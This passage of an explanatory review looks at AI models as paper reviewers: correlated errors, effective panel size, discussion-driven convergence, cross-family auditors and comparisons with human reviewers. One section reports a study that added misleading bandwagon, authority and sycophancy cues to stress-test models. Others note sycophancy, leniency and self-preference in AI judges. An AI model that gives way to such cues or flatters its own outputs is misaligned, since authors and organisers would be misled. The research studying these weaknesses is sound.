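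On Hugging Face, a version of the formula with two kinds of ability split the models into two clusters. The clusters matched who had built the models rather than which subjects the models were good at, and the team concludes that some of these models' shared error is real. The team leaves the question open for HELM, where the models may be too similar to tell.

When two AI reviewers both miss a flaw that is hard to find, it gets through whatever the reason they missed it. The reason matters more when a conference is choosing a remedy. A human reviewer will catch many of these flaws if they are hard only for language models, but may not if they are hard for everyone.

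### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. On two sets of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third set, they chose the likelier of two explanations. Each item in these sets had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. In a fourth test, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

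| Task | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best single judge | Predicted accuracy if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, set 1 | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, set 2 | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
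| Better chatbot answer | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a little unfair, since nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. Some of the errors are also on ambiguous items where a minority of people agreed with the models. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

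Two results from Kohli's human labels suggest that much of what the models get wrong together is not especially hard for people. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the first set, or 13.5% with finer groups. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on these tasks, although this treats people as interchangeable.

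Larger panels have done little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three kinds of item and found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. When the aim was instead to reproduce the full spread of human opinion on each item, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is small. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it was more accurate than any single combination.

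Running the same model several times adds almost nothing to a single review. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. On three of four data sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and at about 0.6 between answers from two different models. At a correlation of 0.9, three reviews from one model are worth 1.07 independent reviews.

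### Choosing models that err differently

The studies disagree about how much it helps to pick judges from different developers. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but some of the within-family pairs may be one model with two prompts. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05 between within-family and cross-family correlations on the first set of sentence pairs. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93.

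Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models with less correlated errors still accepted the same false claims about as often. They tested 15 downloadable models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of these shared errors, and the models' separate error rates account for the rest.

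Choosing judges by their behaviour works better. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In every case they could raise the effective number of judges by at least 25% and slightly improve accuracy. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy and took the place of top models that duplicated one another. This search used known answers, which a conference would not have for new papers.

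In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to predict shared errors without using benchmark answers. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' responses together. If one response helps to compress the other, the two have similar structure. Adjusted for length and choice of characters, this measure predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, but only modestly (an average correlation of −0.22 between difference in structure and shared errors). Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was held constant.

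Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally able panels not chosen this way. Choosing for difference therefore reduced wrong answers by about a tenth, using a measure that any organiser could compute. The modest size of the gain also suggests that the available models differ little from one another.

### Where the shared errors come from

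Researchers usually give three reasons why different models make the same mistakes: developers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar methods, and train models on one another's outputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggested that shared data, similar feedback training and similar architecture were responsible, but didn't test any of these explanations. Part of the correlation would exist even among unrelated forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

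The evidence on shared data is indirect. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined why a model gives similar responses when asked the same open-ended question many times. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training and taught it to follow instructions with about 1,000 examples. When the examples included the metaphor "time is a sandwich", the model did not pick it up and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. When they added a metaphor the model already favoured, the model used it much more often. Chat training therefore seems to amplify habits from the earlier training on general text and rarely creates new ones, although the model did learn an odd metaphor when it was repeated five to seven times.

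This experiment suggests that a model's preference for certain metaphors arises in the early training stage, though not necessarily from the data, because how often a metaphor appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which one the model would favour. The experiment also measured repetition within one model rather than errors shared between two.

The probe results of Gorbett and colleagues fit the same account. The probes, which read the models' internal activity, made fewer errors than the written answers, but their errors were about as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the written answers). This suggests that shared errors don't arise only when models put their answers into words. However, the probes were trained on labelled claims, which could have given them some errors in common.

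Researchers have tested the effect of shared methods slightly more directly. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with chat training. They also found that a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) followed two series of models through training and found that their answers grew closer in meaning during training on human or automated preferences. If Tieman and Markou are right, however, similarity of answers is a weak guide to shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised decision models. It lists several possible causes, including shared training and literal reading of the marking instructions, but concludes that its data cannot separate them.

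Training a model on another model's output can pass on errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) describes the general statistical problem, in which a student that learns to match its teacher's predictions also learns the teacher's systematic mistakes, and more data of the same kind does not correct them. Training on other models' output seems to be common. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) checked whether models gave responses similar to other models' or misstated their own identity. It found strong signs of such training in most of the models it tested, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

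Yet Claude and Gemini also had the most correlated errors of any pair in Kohli's panel. The two studies used different model versions and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models can share many errors without one having learned from the other. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would train otherwise identical models with and without a common teacher, or with and without overlapping data, and compare their errors. The main obstacle, according to Goel and colleagues, is that nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

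## What happens when a panel of AI reviewers judges a paper

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from short questions with known answers, but Mueller (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues measured them on real papers in *Second Opinions or Echoes*. The team had up to eight models review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The panels then went through a rebuttal, a discussion and an area chair's decision, and the team compared each stage with the conference's records.

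AI-generated papers were rare in those years, so the study mainly tests shared errors and offers little evidence on whether AI reviewers favour machine-written text.

### Eight models worth two or three people

Scores from each of the eight models agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and those from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed most closely. But the combined score of all eight agreed with human ratings only as well as the combined score of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

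A short calculation shows how one model can match one person while eight models do no better than three people. Suppose each reviewer's scores have correlation *h* with those of a human outside the panel, and correlation *r* with those of every other panel member. If all scores have the same spread, the average of *n* reviewers correlates with the outside human's scores at

*h*/√[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

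A high *r* limits how much a larger panel can help. With the correlations that Baumann and colleagues found on 60 ICLR papers (0.14 between two people, 0.15 between an AI reviewer and a person, and 0.49 between GPT and Claude), the formula gives these correlations with an outside human reviewer:

| Reviewers on the panel | Human panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
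| 8 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Eight such AI reviewers would be worth about 2.5 human reviewers, and an unlimited number about 3.0. The close match with Mueller's range may be partly luck, since correlations from 60 papers are imprecise. The effective-number formula for correlated errors would give a different figure, because it converts a panel into an equivalent number of fully independent judges, and human reviewers are not fully independent.

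A panel of models is still better than one model. *ReviewerToo* (2025), an earlier system of AI reviewers, got consistently better results from combined reviews than from single ones, and its best results came from a model that wrote a metareview based on all the reviews. This fits Mueller's result, since 2.4 to 3.0 reviews' worth of judgement is more than one, though much less than the eight a conference pays for.

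All of these figures treat human judgement as the correct answer, which puts the models at a disadvantage. If human reviewers all undervalue a certain kind of paper, their mistake becomes part of the standard, whereas a similar mistake shared by the models counts as an error. The models would also appear to make correlated errors if they had all noticed something true that the human reviewers had missed. The 2.4 to 3.0 figure therefore describes how well a panel predicts human opinion, and could be higher or lower for another measure, such as whether a paper's results replicate.

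The models may also have memorized some of the human reviews. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) does not compare AI and human reviews of the same ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024, because the models were probably trained on both the papers and their reviews. Most of Mueller's submissions come from the same period. A model that has memorized a paper's reviews will agree with them more closely than it would with reviews of a new paper, so the agreement between single models and people could be overstated.

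### Weaknesses that no model mentions

Mueller's team also compared the content of the reviews. Even with all eight reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

If eight reviewers worked independently and each missed 70% of the weaknesses, all eight would miss only about 6% (0.7⁸). To miss between 33% and 47% together, each would have to miss about 87% to 91%. The more likely explanation is that the models look for similar things, so the eighth review mostly repeats the first seven. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of a paper resemble one another more than human reviews do, which supports this explanation.

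However, a new panel of people would also miss many of these weaknesses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The overlap between reviewers of the same paper was 21% for AI reviewers and 3% for human reviewers. If two people rarely raise the same point, many human complaints are ones that most other reviewers would not make, and some are probably matters of taste or misunderstandings. A panel that missed 40% of these complaints has not necessarily missed 40% of the real flaws.

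The main measure also doesn't count valid points that only the models raised. Such points are common, at least for the Nature papers, where 26% of all issues came only from AI reviewers. A panel of models could therefore miss many human complaints and still give authors a useful list of problems. Mueller similarly describes current AI reviews as useful for surfacing concerns, but advises against relying on a full AI panel to score papers without a person involved.

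Models did the matching by judging whether a review mentioned a given weakness, and the team checked their judgements against human annotations. This is a reasonable way to handle thousands of reviews, but the measured share of missed weaknesses would be wrong if the models were too strict or too generous in deciding that two complaints were the same.

### Rebuttal and discussion

In Mueller's experiments, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but did not become more consistent with human ratings. The models also moved together in response to the rebuttal, and the errors they shared at the start persisted through to the decision. Discussion should help a panel when one reviewer has noticed a flaw the others missed, because that reviewer can explain it and the others can check it and move their scores towards the better-informed one.

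Reviewers can converge without learning anything if each one moves towards the average. Suppose four reviewers give a paper scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the paper deserves a 5. Each then moves halfway to the panel's average of 6.5, so the new scores are 5.75, 6.25, 6.75 and 7.25. The range has halved, but the average is still 6.5, 1.5 points too high, and the one reviewer who had the correct score no longer does.

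The agreement in these final scores came from the discussion, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. An area chair may still trust them more than the first scores because the reviewers agree. The scores that reviewers gave before reading one another's reviews better reflect how much they disagreed, so a conference could keep both sets.

Human reviewers behave similarly. *The Review Lottery* (2026) describes earlier studies of them, including one from a large conference on language processing in which a reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. At ICLR, disagreement fell by about 9% to 10% after the rebuttal. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites studies of grant panels in which discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels that judged the same applications.

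Human and AI panels can both converge, but convergence probably does more damage in an AI panel. Its members' errors are more highly correlated from the start, so averaging their scores cancels fewer of them.

### The area chair's decision

In the last stage, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews.

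All nine AI chairs recommended accepting one paper that a conference had rejected when they read the AI reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews. The chairs were the same models both times, so in this case the mistake, if there was one, came from the reviews and not from the chairs.

The nine chairs unanimously contradict the conference far too often for their decisions to be independent. If each chair independently went against the conference on 30% of papers, all nine would do so on about one paper in 50,000. But the chairs all read the same reviews, so they would tend to agree even if they had nothing else in common. A second chair's opinion adds little when both chairs rely on the same reviews.

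The comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% also favors the human reviews, because the conference read those same reviews before making its decision. A chair who reads them has much of the information that led to the decision. A chair who read reviews from a second group of people would probably contradict the conference more than 5.8% of the time, so some of the 5.4-point difference may reflect which reviews the conference used rather than the quality of human reviewing. The fairest baseline would give the AI chairs a new set of human reviews.

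Conference decisions can also be wrong. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate human committees, which disagreed about roughly 23% of them. When nine models unanimously disagree with a conference's decision, the models may occasionally be right. They may also benefit from hindsight, because a model trained after 2023 could have data showing that a paper rejected in 2021 later became influential. The 11.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an AI committee would be wrong, but these possibilities do not explain away the finding that such a committee's mistakes can pass through every stage without dissent.

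### Why the remedies failed

Mueller's team tried six ways of making the panel more independent, including diversifying the models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging reviewers from conforming. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores, though some may have done one without the other. There are good reasons to expect that trade-off.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.10. A similar drop in the correlation between AI reviewers' scores, from 0.49 to 0.39, would make the panel of eight in the earlier calculation worth 3.2 human reviewers instead of 2.5. This assumes that the new models agree with people as closely as the old ones did, but models chosen because they disagree with one another can easily be worse reviewers. If each model's correlation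 with human scores also fell, from 0.15 to 0.13, the panel would be worth only 2.1 human reviewers, less than before the change.

The panel in this study also had little room to become more diverse, since it already included eight model families from companies in the United States and China.

Reminding every reviewer to check for commonly missed weaknesses, such as unfair baselines, may lead them to find more of them. But if all eight receive the same reminder, they will also raise the same false alarms, and their scores may move down together. The panel would then catch more weaknesses without becoming more independent. The reminder also helps only with weaknesses that somebody already knows the models tend to miss.

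Telling reviewers not to conform may stop them from copying one another during the discussion, but it cannot change the errors they already shared when it began. A model can also follow the instruction by disagreeing for the sake of it, which makes the scores more varied but no more accurate. These explanations are inferences from how the errors arise, not results of the experiment. They suggest that a seventh remedy that rearranges the same models or rewrites their instructions is unlikely to do much better.

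### An auditor from another family

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. One model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. A second model, the auditor, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then gives the final verdict. The team wanted to know whether the auditor should come from the same family as the first model or a different one.

The questions covered maths, chemistry, history and psychology, with 50 from each subject. The team added a misleading cue to each question, without changing the question or its correct answer. The cue was of one of four types:

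- a claim that most people chose a certain option (bandwagon)
- a claim that experts recommend it (authority)
- an irrelevant remark that mentions it (distraction)
- a statement that the user personally believes it (sycophancy)

Nobody told the auditor to look for bias. In the cross-family tests, the first model was always Qwen2.5-72B.

GPT-4o was a better auditor than a Qwen model on three of the four biases. With the authority cue, accuracy was 66.5% without an audit, 74.0% with a Qwen auditor and 82.8% with GPT-4o. The exception was sycophancy, where accuracy was 64.0% with GPT-4o as auditor, below the 65.5% that Qwen2.5-72B achieved alone. Using GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the auditor raised accuracy on sycophancy to 89.0%.

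Model size confounded the comparison between families, because the first model in the same-family chain was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the auditor worse reasoning to correct. The test also covered only one family. With 200 questions per bias, the difference between 74.0% and 82.8% is barely larger than chance would be expected to produce if the two results are treated as independent samples.

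Other results suggest that being different from other models does not in itself make a model a good auditor. Kimi-K2.5 was the least similar to the other models, as measured by their responses to five test prompts. It also resisted the cues well when it answered alone, with 87.5% accuracy on bandwagon questions and 82.0% on authority questions. But when it audited Qwen's reasoning, accuracy was only 40.0% and 50.0%. GPT-4o, the best auditor on three of the biases, was about as similar to the Qwen models as models from the same family usually are to each other. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that an organiser has to test how well a model audits, because neither its independence nor its accuracy when answering alone predicts this.

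When GPT-4o audited every question, accuracy rose only from 80.5% to 82.4% across the four biases. Choosing the best auditor for each bias raised it to 88.4%, but this requires knowing which bias is present. A conference chair would not know which one, if any, had affected a particular review.

This study and Mueller's can both be right, because the second model had to fix a different kind of mistake in each. The misleading cues pushed Qwen away from answers it could often have found without them. Qwen's reasoning often showed this, so another model could see that it had accepted a claim because experts supposedly endorsed it. But when a reviewer doesn't notice a weakness, the review contains nothing about it for an auditor to question. The auditor has to find the weakness in the paper, and won't find it if both models share the blind spot.

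An auditor is worth having even if it corrects only some errors, but a panel regains independence only if most of the correlation between its members' errors is removed. The choice of model family removes only part of that correlation.

Kimi's poor record as an auditor resembles a result from Mueller's discussions, where a model that resisted misleading cues by itself did far worse after reading another model's faulty reasoning. A conference that wants an independent second opinion from a model should probably have it review the paper before showing it the first review.

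### Random variation and shared error

An operator can also run the same model on the same paper many times. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland did this for 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with ten runs per paper and nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were in the low thirties.

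Voss is too harsh in treating these results as a failure of the most basic requirement of reviewing, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model that gives its usual score 94% of the time, independently in each run, would give the same score in all ten runs for only about 54% of papers. The scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Human reviewers of the same paper often differ by much more than one point.

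Other tests found a similar amount of variation. In *Style over Substance* (2026), most models' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across ten reviews of the same paper, though one reached 1.24. Task design matters too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, two models that gave only a rating, without a written review, changed it between two runs for just 5% and 6% of papers.

Averaging removes this kind of variation but leaves shared error in place. To see the difference, write a model's error on a paper as the sum of three independent parts: an error that all models share, an error specific to that model, and random variation between runs. With *J* models and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average error is

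shared + specific/*J* + random/(*J* × *K*).

For example, let the shared part have a variance of 1, the specific part 0.5 and the random part 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs). The first two values are invented.

| Reviews averaged | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| One model, one run | 1.75 |
| One model, ten runs | 1.53 |
| Eight models, one run each | 1.09 |
| Eight models, ten runs each | 1.07 |

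Ten runs of one model remove most of the random error but no other error. One run of each of eight models reduces the variance more, because it also reduces the errors specific to each model. But even 80 reviews cannot bring the variance below 1, the part that all models share. Yang and colleagues measured consistency, which depends only on the random error, so a perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about every paper.

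Averaging repeated ratings helps most when a model's ratings vary widely between runs. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a single run of GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.417, where 1 means that repeated runs rank papers identically. Averaging brought the model's ratings closer to the human reference. By a standard formula, an average of ten runs would have a reliability of about 0.88, and its correlation with any outside measure would be about 45% higher than that of one run. That increase could not exceed 55%, however many runs were averaged. When reviewers' scores determined the correct decisions and the acceptance rate was realistic, none of the study's review methods was more accurate than rejecting every paper. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models do better, but averaging can raise any model's correlation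 with an outside measure only so far.

Leniency is a shared error that is easy to see. In the disclosure experiment, three of the six AI reviewers gave 150 ICLR 2026 papers average ratings between 7.73 and 8.43, and rated at least 96% of them a weak accept or higher. A fourth, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was stricter, averaging 6.60, but still rated 80% a weak accept or higher. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions that year. Averaging these four reviewers' ratings would produce very stable scores but still recommend far too many papers. An organiser can correct general leniency by raising the acceptance threshold, but this does not work for an error that affects only some papers, because the organiser does not know which scores to adjust.

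Repeated runs of one model also can't show how its verdicts will change when the developer updates it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had 20 models, including several versions each of GPT, Claude and Gemini, review papers with the ICLR 2027 form. Verdicts on the same papers shifted by about 50 percentage points between versions. Because the shift is systematic, ten runs of either version would agree with one another and fail to reveal it. A conference that switched versions halfway through reviewing would hold authors to two different standards, even if each version's scores were perfectly repeatable.

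## What AI reviewers and human reviewers each catch

Using both human and AI reviewers makes sense for a conference only if each catches problems the other misses. Otherwise, the conference could drop one and still find the same problems.

### AI reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the best result so far for AI reviewers. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so these reviews are a tougher test than the hurried, unpaid ones that most journals receive.

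The sample covers 124 drafts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the experts' own instructions and no tools, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each draft, overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources. Three former journal editors also compared some of the pairs. The AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The AI reviews cited no made-up sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third that of the human reviews.

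Since most of these verdicts came from one AI system judging another, the study could itself be an example of the echo chamber. To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different developer, which rules out self-preference. According to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 read each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. When GPT-5.5 also had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

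The team also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews still came out ahead, as they did among reviews of similar length. A preference for AI prose or long reviews is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But rewriting doesn't change which points the reviews make. If GPT-5.5 and Claude have similar standards for what a good review should contain, GPT-5.5 will prefer Claude's choice of points however they are worded. That is plausible, since GPT's and Claude's scores for the same papers correlate much more strongly than two people's do.

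The editors are the best safeguard against this. Each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair, and together they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be about 70% to 95%. The uncertainty is larger because there were only three editors, but people clearly can prefer these reviews too.

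Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields and that the sample contained little qualitative research, though he credits the study's many robustness checks. Li's objection is more serious, because someone who hasn't studied a paper can tell whether a review is clear and thorough but will struggle to notice that it overlooks the main flaw.

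Authors know their papers better than other readers do, but they may prefer reviews that ask for less work. The surveys of authors that Li found had conflicting results. In one by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors at AAAI's 2026 conference preferred the AI reviews in more categories. Their main complaints about the AI reviews were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity.

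The low rate of incorrect claims has a similar limit, because a review can contain no false statements and still miss the error that invalidates a paper. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved papers, or what would happen if everyone relied on AI reviewers. They also did not test whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish, a question that rapidPeer tells its experts not to focus on.

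### Criticisms rated one at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could search the web and open the papers' supplementary files and code.

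The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. A criticism earned full marks if it was correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Full marks |
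|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. Only GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of criticisms with full marks than the best human, by 11.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3).

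These are averages per criticism, and the models could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average, including minor ones that a reviewer limited to five would leave out. The cap therefore probably raised the average significance of the models' criticisms, but it also limited how much they could contribute. Full marks went to 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many fully useful points from the best human.

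The accuracy results seem to contradict King and Worthington, who found far fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models the scientists rated, which may explain some of the difference. Its task was also easier in one respect, because it read a single manuscript. Most of the Nature-family papers came with supplementary files and code, and the models sometimes lost track of what these contained.

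### What each side misses

The scientists' written comments help explain their ratings. Their most common complaint about the AI reviews, made in 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN because outsiders could not reproduce its analysis from the published details. The scientist who rated this point agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because CERN's research groups normally keep such material internal. Experts can judge well what authors in their field can reasonably provide, but they are less likely to credit a criticism of the norm itself.

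Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 described criticisms that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper gave an equation and several lines of explanation for that correction.

The AI reviewers did best at laborious checking. The scientists praised them for examining statistics and methods (45 comments), reading the submitted code (28) and noticing inconsistencies between sections (15). In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the point said they did not regularly read code because it takes too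 long.

Human and AI reviewers often looked at the same part of a paper but criticised different things about it. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 164 human-labelled pairs of criticisms, then used it to match the reviewers' criticisms and corrected the results for its error rate.

| Second reviewer or panel | Share of a human's criticisms about a part of the paper that the second also criticised | Share for which the second made the same criticism |
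|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer therefore repeats about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human reviewer does. Three AI reviewers matched 59.2% of the human criticisms that earned full marks, so the points they missed were weaker than average. They still missed about two fifths of those top-rated criticisms, and Mueller's larger AI panels similarly missed between a third and almost half of the weaknesses that people had raised.

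AI and human reviewers each make points that the other misses, and many of these points are good. Of the 26% of AI criticisms that no human reviewer made, 81.8% were correct and 48.1% earned full marks, compared with 84.4% and 54.8% of those that human reviewers also made.

### Longer lists of points

AI reviewers can also catch more weaknesses simply by writing more. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised for each of 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, then measured what share of them another review also raised. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised 52% and a human reviewer left out of the pool raised 27%. For *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%.

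But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 points, compared with 11 for human reviews. To make the comparison fairer, the team cut each review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer raised for that paper, averaging over all possible selections. This removed most of GPT-5's lead, leaving its coverage about the same as a human reviewer's. Llama 4 and Qwen3 also came close to human coverage.

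This correction may be too strict. Picking 11 of 36 points at random gives each one only a 31% chance of being kept, whereas a model asked for its 11 best points would probably keep more of the important ones. GPT-5 covered serious weaknesses better than minor ones (46% of those classed as essential, 34% of recommended changes and 12% of minor ones), so its extra points were not all nitpicks.

How much the extra points matter depends on whether the author has to answer them. An author who wants private feedback can skim 36 points and ignore most of them, but Li points out that in a normal review cycle the author has to answer every one. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect that process. The AI reviewers more often asked for new experiments or analyses, while people more often asked for clarification or changes to the text. Long AI reviews could therefore give authors a lot of work even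 when most of the points are reasonable.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with AI judges, which can rate a review highly even if its verdict on the paper is nearly useless. GPT-5, as the judge, gave its own ICLR reviews an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5. Self-preference may have contributed to that gap. But GPT-5 also gave Qwen3's reviews 5.8, although the scores Qwen3 gave papers barely distinguished accepted from rejected ones.

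### Different topics

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared which topics human reviewers and 12 models criticized in 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human reviewers did. The gap was 15.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20.4 for GPT-5-mini. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility, by up to 13.1 points. The models' choice of topics was usually closer to that of the human reviewers when listing strengths than when listing weaknesses.

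A smaller share does not have to mean fewer comments. If two of a person's five criticisms concern clarity, the share is 40%, but if a model makes the same two among ten, the share is 20%. This could explain part of the gap, since most of the models' reviews were two to three times as long as the human ones. The prompt also told the models to assess reproducibility as one of six set topics, which may have led them to raise it more often.

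Still, models could plausibly miss unclear writing. A person who gets lost in a dense argument has direct evidence that other readers will too, but a model may follow the same text easily or fill in a skipped step without noticing the omission. If so, human reviewers remain useful for judging clarity even where a model checks the methods better. The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the closest to people in their choice of topics.

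### Two medical journals

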